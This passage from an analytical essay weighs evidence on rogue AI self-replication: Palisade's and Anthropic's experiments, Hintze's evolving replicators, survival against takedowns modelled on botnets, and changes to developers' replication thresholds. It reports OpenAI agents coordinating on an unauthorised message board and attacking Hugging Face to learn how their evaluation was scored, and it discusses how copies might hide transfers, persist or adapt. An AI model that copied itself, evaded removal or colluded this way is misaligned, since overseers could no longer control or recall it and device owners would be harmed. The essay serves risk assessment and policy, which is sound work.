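O'Reilly, the security specialist quoted earlier, had two main criticisms of Palisade's experiment. The first was that the targets were too easy. "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases," he told The Guardian, as quoted by Futurism. He still thought the research was valuable, but expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

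Air and colleagues largely concede this. They list the defences their targets lacked and add that real web applications rarely expose the kind of login details their agents found. They reply that exploitation skills are improving separately and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, and the milestones show that most of Opus's improvement came at that stage. But a forecast of whether a rogue AI could spread has to include the break-in. If an agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time on Palisade's targets could break into only one real server in fifty, its overall success rate would be below 2 per cent, and it would need more than 60 tries, on average, to replace itself.

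O'Reilly's second criticism was that the copies would be too conspicuous. He said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be like "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". Palisade's researchers agree that large transfers, new model servers and unusual GPU use are all detectable in principle. They argue that detection would be harder in practice because companies that work with AI often move large models and run them on GPUs. They also think copies could appear faster than people could investigate and remove them.

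Their comparison with Mandiant's ten days is less convincing. That figure covers intrusions in general, and an intruder who transfers a large language model is much easier to spot than one who copies a few documents. A company might take ten days to notice the copied documents but only an hour to notice the model transfer. Palisade's experiment could not measure detection time because nobody was watching the targets.

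The size of the transfer is less of a fixed obstacle. O'Reilly's figure is close to the 119 GB that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up, but Qwen3.6-27B did better in the same test with weights of about 54 GB. Compressed to half a byte per weight, that model would take up about 14 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry in under 20 minutes. Palisade did not measure how much this compression would lower the model's success rate. In the Toronto design, most copies do not need to receive any weights, but they depend on the few machines that have them.

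O'Reilly thought nobody had previously shown an AI model using security flaws to copy itself onto a new server. But after Anthropic published its warning about household devices, Bonifacic (2026) called the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* One outside expert told Live Science that self-replicating AI was probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary attacks.

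A copy would also be easier to notice in some places than in others. A transfer of 50 GB or more would stand out in an ordinary office, but such an office has few GPUs that could run the model. Companies with many suitable GPUs are more likely to be moving large models around already, so O'Reilly's objection is weaker for the places a rogue AI would most need to reach.

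## Whether the copies could adapt and survive removal

A population of copies can last only if it replaces the copies people remove and finds new methods when old ones stop working. The replication experiments described so far tested little of this, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. UK AISI's RepliBench covers persistence, but only in short, separate tasks. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from botnets, which people have been trying to remove for decades.

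### Anthropic's study of household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the study behind the warnings about television boxes quoted earlier. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considered a model that spreads through cheap internet-connected devices and takes its weights with it. The copies would pay no rent and could not be shut down from a central point. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers compared such a population to a slow "digital slime mold".

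The study divides the cycle into five steps, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The model finds a target, gains the right to run code on it, transfers the weights and supporting software, starts inference there, and tries to repeat the process from the new device. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this cycle in separate experiments.

The researchers first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 13 GB, and no box had more than 4 GB of memory. They therefore put two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, on each box, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes. Every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn, and the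 system produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-word email would take about half an hour.

A single box can run only a much weaker model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a Google model with one billion weights on a home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it three devices to control. The model followed his rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one informal test, and 4 GB could hold a model several times larger, though not one with close to 26 billion weights.

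Another experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion weights, could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. Tom's Hardware reports that these included small NVIDIA boards, Apple computers, a gaming PC and several kinds of data-centre chip. Few of these machines resemble a smart oven. Malware authors normally have to prepare a version of their program for each type of device, but a model that can work out the installation for itself might spread to devices that its creators had never considered.

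The test of the full cycle, described earlier, used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but it installed small Llama models rather than copies of itself. With only five trials, its true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the test "was engineered to succeed", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers launched the agents with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target devices required no password. Telling an agent to spread is reasonable in a test of ability. Leaving the devices open is a more serious limitation, and Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on real-world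 success. However, some cheap TV boxes do leave the factory with the same debugging port open, as Centrum.cz points out. The experiment is therefore informative about the worst-protected devices but not very informative about others. Zhou and Freeman also write, in a line that Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The small-model forecast mentioned earlier comes from Zhou and Freeman, who projected that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They based this on past improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

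The general trend is well supported. Puri (2026), who collected past benchmark results for over 5,000 language models, also describes abilities spreading from the leading models to ones that run on consumer devices. The date is less certain. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Bonifacic that he would have predicted summer 2027, but acknowledged that Anthropic might know more than he did about coming models.

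The bigger problem is that the forecast uses general ability to predict success at a particular task. Two models can have the same overall score while one is much better at completing a long sequence of steps, which is where small models fail. Results also depend heavily on the task. Air and colleagues reported in May that, in Palisade's tests, a model with 27 billion weights had broken into a machine and installed itself in a third of its runs. By one measure, small models had reached the required level months before Anthropic's forecast.

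*Self-Replicating Language Models*, a November 2026 paper by the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze, points to the opposite conclusion. Hintze (2026) asked models to write a program that builds and trains a tiny language model capable of reproducing that program. Five flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights. None of the eighteen models of up to 30 billion weights that Hintze ran on local machines succeeded. He had compressed those models to half a byte per weight and gave most of the larger ones only one conversation, so they might have done better under other conditions. But a model on a TV box would need similar compression.

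Even if the forecast is right, the hardware will still be a serious limitation. A model with 30 billion weights that matched GLM-5.2 would need about as many TV boxes as Gemma did and would probably run about as slowly.

### What two million devices could do

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices at its peak. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with 15 devices to each copy. Together they would have about as much inference capacity as 40 H100 GPUs. Runpod's December price for an H100 was $4.39 an hour, so renting 40 would cost about $4,200 a day.

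This is very little capacity for two million stolen devices, and Tom's Hardware reasonably describes it as "not particularly intimidating". The real figure could be even lower, because the boxes in the experiment shared a local network, whereas boxes in different homes would have to communicate over the internet. If each of the 15 hand-offs took 0.05 seconds longer, the speed would fall from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens a second. The capacity would also be split into 133,000 slow pieces, which is fine for many small independent jobs but bad for one long task. But a replicator might find better hardware than TV boxes, such as gaming PCs.

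Tom's Hardware also objects that the copies would spread too slowly. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can start running in seconds and reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each.

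A growing population would share that total amount of work, however. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each copy of Gemma produced another every 71 to 150 hours, without losses or a shortage of targets, the population would reach that size in 50 to 106 days. Slow spread therefore does not rule out a large population, but it would give defenders weeks or months to respond, whereas a conventional worm might spread as far in an afternoon. A replicator could save time by using ordinary code for routine installations and the model only when something unexpected happened. Tom's Hardware discusses such a hybrid, which would also not need a model on every device.

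The remaining objection is that the copies would be easy to detect. Tom's Hardware expects "tremendous network traffic", both from the model files and from the messages between boxes sharing a model. The files are the more serious problem, although Anthropic notes that the devices could download the weights from a public site, which would look more ordinary. For each new token, a box passes on only a few thousand numbers, or several kilobytes, so at 0.39 tokens a second the messages would produce far less traffic than a video call. Reading a long prompt would produce much more. Few people monitor their television's traffic, so detection would mostly depend on internet providers.

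### Learning that copies pass on in notes

A population of copies with identical weights can still adapt if each copy leaves instructions for the next. This requires no training, because a model can use the instructions as soon as its scaffold puts them in the prompt.

In a test by Anthropic, Qwen3.5-9B set up inference 45 per cent of the time in the first generation. When it passed notes on to later generations, the success rate rose to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to Centrum.cz.

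If each attempt took 51 hours and failures took as long as successes, a slow replicator would need about 113 hours on average to produce a working copy at a 45 per cent success rate, and about 61 hours at 84 per cent. The notes would therefore nearly double the rate at which the population could grow. They might also shorten each attempt, because the model would not have to search for the right settings.

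Notes on setting up software are easy to write, though, because the next device of the same type will behave like the last one and the model can check whether the installation worked. Advice about avoiding removal is harder to write. A removed copy cannot record how someone found it, so the surviving copies would detect only that it had stopped responding. They might misidentify the cause, or credit their own habits for their survival when they had only been lucky.

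Notes could also help defenders. Anyone who captures a copy can read what it has learned and where it expects to go next, and might plant false advice for other copies. Anthropic's experiment showed that notes can improve an installation, but it had no defenders, so it did not test whether notes can help a population of copies survive a campaign to remove them.

### Heritable changes to weights and code

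Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose argument for rogue replication appeared earlier, expected selection to favour the copies that were best at preserving themselves. Selection requires copies to differ in ways that their descendants inherit and that affect how many descendants they have. Hintze tested whether language models can meet these conditions. Copying the weights file, the obvious method of replication, does not meet them, because every copy is identical and selection has nothing to act on.

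Hintze therefore tried methods that introduce changes. Most of his experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, because rebuilding them in every generation took little compute. In the simplest version, a short program served as the genome. Running it created a new model and trained that model to write out the program again. The new model occasionally got a character wrong, and these errors were the mutations.

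Hintze followed this program for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies and the other 17 had fatal mutations. In one, a garbled file name put the new model where the system would not find it. Almost any random change to such compact code breaks it. Hintze also added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program. A harmless mutation appeared in one comment, and the descendants inherited it.

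Selection could then work if some mutations were survivable. Hintze built a deliberately poor replicator whose settings could change slightly without breaking the program, and let 100 of them compete for computing power. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. In a separate lineage, he confined most of the variation to a small table that controlled a simple block-catching game. The lineage played the game perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU.

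Mutating the weights themselves worked much worse. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. The starting model got 50 per cent of the trials in the block-catching game right, and its surviving descendants averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that caused mutations, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Most mutations are harmful, so selection tends to favour accurate copying, which leaves a population less able to adapt.

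Hintze also tried to use a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to train a new model with the same abilities. After two days on an H200, the new model could write out the genome almost perfectly, but on benchmarks it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimated that training 100 better copies on one high-end gaming card would take about four and a half years.

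These results are good evidence that random mutation would not help a large model adapt quickly. They are less relevant to an agent that changes its own software on purpose. A capable agent can write a new version of its scaffold, test it and keep the old one if the new one fails, which avoids most of the fatal errors that dominated Hintze's experiments. An agent could also fine-tune a copy of its weights on data it had collected. Hintze describes this as the main remaining way for large models to adapt but did not test it. Fine-tuning usually takes far more memory than inference, so it would suit an agent on rented GPUs much better than one on TV boxes.

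A rogue population could improve more easily by downloading a better open-weight model whenever one was released and giving it the population's notes and instructions. The model's developers would already have done the expensive work, and the improvement could be larger than any the population could achieve on its own. But the new model might refuse the instructions, and the population would depend on companies that might stop releasing their weights.

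Changes over generations could also weaken a population's original purpose. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and after 300 steps 26 of them had mutated. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that could rewrite their own instructions. If they did so repeatedly, they might similarly lose the parts that did not help them spread. A population that began with a complicated goal might then end up doing little except copying itself. However, Hintze's errors were random, so they are only a loose guide to how a language model edits text.

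### How botnets ended

Botnets resemble a population of AI copies in that they run on machines whose owners do not know about them, constantly lose members, and face attempts by authorities and security companies to shut them down. Those attempts had very different results for three well-known botnets.

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and spread through poorly protected routers and cameras. Bonifacic recounts that an attack that autumn disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Amazon, PayPal and Reddit. By then Mirai's creators had published its code. In December 2017 three men pleaded guilty to creating it, but other criminals kept building new botnets from the code. The original network was short-lived, but its software has lasted for a decade because people found it useful.

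Conficker, a worm, infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. A coalition of companies and researchers cut it off from its operators by taking control of the web addresses through which the operators could have sent it instructions. Many computers stayed infected for years afterwards, but nobody could use them for much.

The Kimwolf botnet shows why such a network can be so hard to remove. It included more than 1.8 million Android devices by 2025, according to Cybernews, and researchers at the security company Synthient documented it at the start of 2026. Some of the boxes it used were already vulnerable when they left the factory. Shutting down the operators' servers doesn't fix that vulnerability, so another botnet can take over the same boxes. The 2025 takedown described earlier also left machines vulnerable, and criminals recaptured them.

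Internet providers can do more, because they can identify infected customers and restrict their connections until the customers clean up their devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that this quarantine removed 92 per cent of Mirai infections within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notification. The second figure is high partly because Mirai ran only in a device's memory and disappeared when the device restarted.

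These figures allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's set-up times. If the same proportion of infections disappears each day, an infected device stays infected for an average of 10.4 days without notification and 5.5 days with quarantine. As in the earlier calculation, a population tends to grow if each copy makes more than one new copy before someone removes it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same point, saying that even a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others. Using the longest set-up times gives these results:

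| Model and success rate | Days to make a working copy | New copies per copy, no notification | New copies per copy, quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 45% (no notes) | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 84% (best result with notes) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, 100% (assumed) | 6.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Quarantine would make the slowest version of Gemma die out, whereas the same population would grow if customers were left to deal with the problem themselves. The notes that Qwen passed on nearly cancel out the benefit of quarantine. These numbers include only the time needed to set up inference, and a real replicator would also need time to find targets, break in and transfer the weights. But it could save time by reusing code, and unlike Mirai it would probably keep its files in permanent storage, so restarting the device might not remove it.

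The calculation also treats each copy as running on a single device. A copy of Gemma spread over 15 boxes stops working as soon as one drops out. Even without notification, it would lose a box about every 17 hours on average, and under quarantine about every nine hours. To keep running, it would need spare boxes with duplicate layers, which would reduce the number of copies that two million devices could support. Conventional botnets do not have this weakness because each device can send unwanted traffic on its own, so a Kimwolf-sized network would be much more dangerous for flooding websites with traffic than for running AI models.

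Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a major study of Mirai, told Bonifacic that botnets could already spread across many kinds of device, but a person had to do some work for each new kind. He expects AI to take over that work and so "change the economics between attackers and defenders", though he did not think Anthropic had convincingly shown this. If he is right, fixing one flaw would give defenders less time than it does now.

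The absence of a human operator could make an AI botnet either harder or easier to shut down. Conficker was left idle when it was cut off from its command servers, but an AI botnet would not be if each copy could make its own decisions. However, criminals also repair their botnets, replace lost servers and choose new targets after a takedown. An AI population would have to do all of this itself, using models that in October 2026 could not reliably complete a simplified installation sequence.

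### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available evidence of how a large group of agents might cooperate outside a test's intended limits. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

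This shows that agents can share discoveries and divide up work without a person organising them. Rogue copies could use the same abilities to warn each other about a blocked payment route or a newly fixed flaw. But they would need a channel that defenders could not read or shut down, and their messages would give investigators a detailed record of their activity.

People were slow to respond. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. By comparison, Palisade's chain of self-copying agents needed less than three hours to reach three new machines.

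OpenAI's agents were a large and well-coordinated group, but they were not self-sustaining. They ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could still contain them, and they did not have to earn money or replace lost copies. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, a goal that ended with the evaluation.

Commentators disagree about how much the incident should worry people. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the "clearest warning shot so far" that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames companies, arguing that it is "spectacularly negligent" to give agents hacking tools and run them for days without monitoring. Both can be right, since poor supervision let the agents get so far and was so dangerous because they were skilled. Better monitoring would address Newport's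 criticism inside a company, but it would not help with copies running on machines the company cannot see.

The agents' behaviour may also indicate what people could do with a capable open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and that the company was testing them without the extra safeguards it puts on its public models. People can also run an open-weight model without safeguards.

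## Whether replication should be a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around a model's weights. In 2023, both Anthropic and OpenAI treated replication as an ability that could trigger such safeguards, but by the end of February 2026 neither did. Whether this change was a mistake depends on what a replication threshold is for, and on whether other thresholds would trigger safeguards for the same models in time.

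### Anthropic's changing rules

Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". These safeguards included security strong enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights.

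To look for early signs, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic's five provisional examples included spreading an agent to almost undefended machines and adding an administration page to a piece of web software. On a test of five tasks, a model would have to pass three. A model that succeeded at each task in only one try in fifteen would therefore have an even chance of crossing the threshold.

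Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold because it wanted a warning before a model became dangerous. But the tasks also left out much of the problem. Testers supplied a funded cloud account, so the model did not have to earn money or pass identity checks. The agent that spread between machines sent its requests to Anthropic's own service, so it copied a scaffold but no weights. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to persist in the real world. It initially guessed that ASL-4 might cover a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown "in the real world indefinitely", though people could still stop it with a focused effort.

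In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint. Version 2.2 (2025) defines the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of advanced software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it did not automatically trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place, publish an update, and begin testing for its AI research thresholds and other risks. Anthropic explained that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for the ASL-3 standard.

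This argument is reasonable for the five example tasks, since Anthropic had never expected a model that passed them to survive by itself, but it does not rule out a higher threshold. Anthropic did not turn its guess about ASL-4 into a rule in the later versions, so it weakened the early warning without adding the more serious threshold that was meant to follow.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the checkpoint as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

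- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds;
- being able to commit serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies heavily on the AI system;
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, research in important fields.

Replication appears only in the policy's record of past changes.

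Each of Anthropic's capability thresholds now comes with the company's own plans and with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Restoring replication as a threshold would therefore bind Anthropic less than the 2023 threshold did.

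### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved replication from the tracked categories to a list of research topics. As Air and colleagues point out, a model's ability to replicate therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI can release it.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Replication seems to meet the last condition better than most dangers, because the main worry is that nobody could remove all the copies. Replication is harder to call measurable, since tests of separate skills do not show whether an agent would keep itself running.

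*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version omitted this threshold but had others for cyberattacks, AI research and the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

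OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds drew attention in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports outside experts' view that the models that attacked Hugging Face may have entered a risk category that should have made OpenAI pause their development. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached this level.

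OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes for models in research and close monitoring of models used internally. Both would make it harder for an agent to leave the company's computers, whether or not OpenAI has a threshold for replication.

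### Replication in official documents

Official documents tend to treat replication as one part of a broader risk, loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess the same four risks. The code mentions self-replication as one possible source of loss of control, but it lets each company define its own risk tiers, so a company can sign it without setting a threshold for replication.

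The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, also discusses the early signs of these abilities in connection with loss of control.

Some researchers still assess replication separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists self-replication as one of five main risks and defines it as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The team has also added a test in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination. This is closer to what a rogue AI would face than a test without interference, though coping with threats in a test is much easier than evading a security team that is looking for copies.

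### Whether developers loosened the rules as models improved

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses both companies of relaxing their rules during the same twelve months in which success rates in Palisade's experiment rose so sharply. The dates only partly support this:

| Date | Change in policy | Palisade's result for the Claude model released that month |
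|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces its threshold with a checkpoint | None tested |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves replication to its research topics | None tested |
| May 2025 | None | Opus 4: 6% |
| November 2025 | None | Opus 4.5: 16% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the checkpoint | Opus 4.6: 81% |

The two biggest changes came before Anthropic released the oldest Claude model in the experiment. The article also estimates a success rate of about 40 per cent for late 2025, but Palisade measured 16 per cent for Opus 4.5. Palisade published its results in May 2026, too late to influence any of these decisions, although Anthropic may have had similar results of its own.

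The critics are right about the outcome, since neither company had a replication threshold by the time its models became good at these tasks, and Anthropic removed the last formal checkpoint in the month it released the model that did best. That month, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. The company was relying on that threshold, among others, in place of one for replication.

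The developers are right that an AI could succeed in Palisade's experiment, which used undefended machines with planted flaws, and still be far from self-sufficient. The old threshold would also have changed little by 2026, because Anthropic already applied ASL-3 protections to guard against chemical and biological weapons. A higher threshold that required stronger security might have made more difference.

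The article blames commercial incentives, since the skills that let a model replicate also make it more useful to customers, though the timing can't establish that motive. But a company that writes its own thresholds can always find a reason to move one as its models approach it, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the reason is good or just convenient. They could judge more easily if companies said in advance what evidence would make them restore a threshold.

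### A model that nobody could recall

The main argument for a replication threshold is that it marks the point at which a single leak could become a permanent problem. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can usually withdraw the model. But if copies can sustain themselves on other people's machines, withdrawing the original does not stop them. Air and colleagues note that somebody would have to disable every copy.

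If this is the threshold's purpose, it should trigger safeguards that stop the model's weights from leaving the company. These could include stronger protection for the weights, limits on how much data can leave the data centre, and closer monitoring of agents inside the company. There is less reason to restrict ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights. Customers could still use a closed model to spread an open-weight one, as Palisade did with Claude, so developers would also have to watch for that.

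However, replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for losing the ability to recall a dangerous model. A criminal gang that has stolen the weights can keep using them even if the model can't replicate. And a few copies on neglected computers might be impossible to find but too weak to do much harm. If a stolen model can replicate, though, copies could keep running after the police arrest the gang. Replication matters most when the model can also do serious damage, so a threshold might reasonably require both capabilities.

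### Relying on thresholds for other abilities

Many of the skills that replication requires are dangerous by themselves. A model that could repeatedly break into well-defended companies would reach OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity whether or not it copied itself. If models always reached such thresholds before they could replicate, a separate threshold for replication would be redundant. Some of Palisade's results fit this view, because Opus 4 broke into its target every time but rarely installed a working copy.

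Those targets were easy, though, and the order may be different on badly defended machines. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself there, but that doesn't suggest it could attack well-protected companies or automate AI research. An agent that earned its money legitimately would not need to break into anything. Cybersecurity thresholds are therefore a good substitute for a replication threshold if a rogue AI would have to defeat strong defences, but not if it could run on unprotected machines.

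Anthropic's AI research threshold has also become a worse substitute, because the company has raised it. Version 2.2 set the lower of its two AI research thresholds at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.4 requires either that the models be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that there be signs that AI has doubled the pace of progress. A model could probably manage a server and earn $60 a day long before it could replace a leading company's entire research staff.

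The threshold for sabotage is lower, but it applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on and trusts with sensitive assets. That describes a misaligned agent working inside an AI company much better than a copy running on a stranger's computer.

The old checkpoint was closer to what replication requires, because it covered the kind of software work an agent would need to do to install and maintain copies of itself. It was also low enough to give some warning. GPT-5's time horizon was already just above two hours, which suggests that leading models were getting close to the checkpoint at a time when METR still thought rogue replication very unlikely. GPT-5 did not necessarily meet the checkpoint, which required a wide range of tasks and did not specify a 50 per cent success rate.

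A checkpoint that models reach too early is still useful if reaching it only triggers more testing. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research that would require less demanding safeguards. A checkpoint for replication could be one of them.

### Testing survival against defenders

Another option is to ignore scores on separate skills and require an agent to demonstrate the whole ability. The test could be the one suggested earlier for AI worms, with a security team hunting for copies on a realistic network, but it would have to run for weeks. The threshold would then resemble Anthropic's 2023 guess about ASL-4. An agent could not reach it by passing easy tasks, and would not fail because it lacked a skill it didn't need.

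Such a test would be expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that a model would survive for a month in fewer than half of all attempts, testers would need five independent trials in which the defenders remove every copy. A model with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each trial would fail all five only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). Showing that the chance is below one in ten would take 29 such trials (0.9^29 is about 5 per cent). Testers could run these one after another, but that would take nearly two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete, while running them all at once would require 29 networks and many defenders. Even a one-in-ten chance of survival would not be very reassuring if people could launch the agent hundreds of times.

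The result would also depend on the defenders. A model might fail against professionals at a bank but survive for months on home computers. In 2023, Anthropic recognised that a model might need fewer safeguards if society's defences improved. A survival threshold would have to specify whose defences the model was tested against, and testers would have to update the test as real defences changed.

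A more serious problem is that the warning would come late. By the time a model passed a survival test, its developer should already have had stronger security in place, which can take many months to build. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety margin to address this. It planned to test models every time their effective compute increased fourfold, and to set the tests to trigger while effective compute was still about six times below the level that worried it. A survival test would provide no such margin unless an easier test came before it.

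Using both kinds of test would probably be most practical. If a model succeeded on something like Palisade's experiment, its developer would have to strengthen security and prepare a survival test to determine whether the strictest safeguards were necessary. Until the results were in, the developer would treat the model as if it could survive. Similarly, under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below one of its thresholds, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

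### Why thresholds do little about open-weight models

A threshold binds only the developer that adopts it. If Anthropic found that one of its closed models could sustain itself, it could guard the weights more carefully and watch how customers used the model, but it could not stop another company from publishing the weights of an equally capable model. AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in 2025. Anthropic's safeguards might therefore delay the danger by less than a year, even if they worked perfectly.

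Open-weight models are also too widely used to be treated as an exception. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, showing that open models handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025.

A developer of open-weight models could adopt a threshold too, but its only important decision would be whether to release the weights. After release, it cannot add monitoring, and anyone can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic noted that passing the required safety tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with ASL-3 abilities if its weights were public. A serious replication threshold would therefore mean keeping some models closed, which would conflict with the developer's business.

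Open releases also weaken the case for safeguards on closed models. If a free model can already sustain itself, stealing a closed model of the same ability adds little to the danger. In 2023, Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning, writing that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By version 2.2, it had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without adequate protections, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

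Anthropic's preferred solution in version 3.4 is for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers and for countries to coordinate their rules. This would address the problem directly, but only if it covered every country where a company might release such a model, and it would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

Without such rules, a threshold on closed models is useful mainly as a warning. Four to eight months might be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws the closed model exploited, and for hosting companies to improve their checks on new customers, but only if they heard about the result promptly. Anthropic publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, and version 3.4 doesn't require extra reports on replication. If a closed model crossed the threshold just after one report, an open-weight model could catch up before the next.
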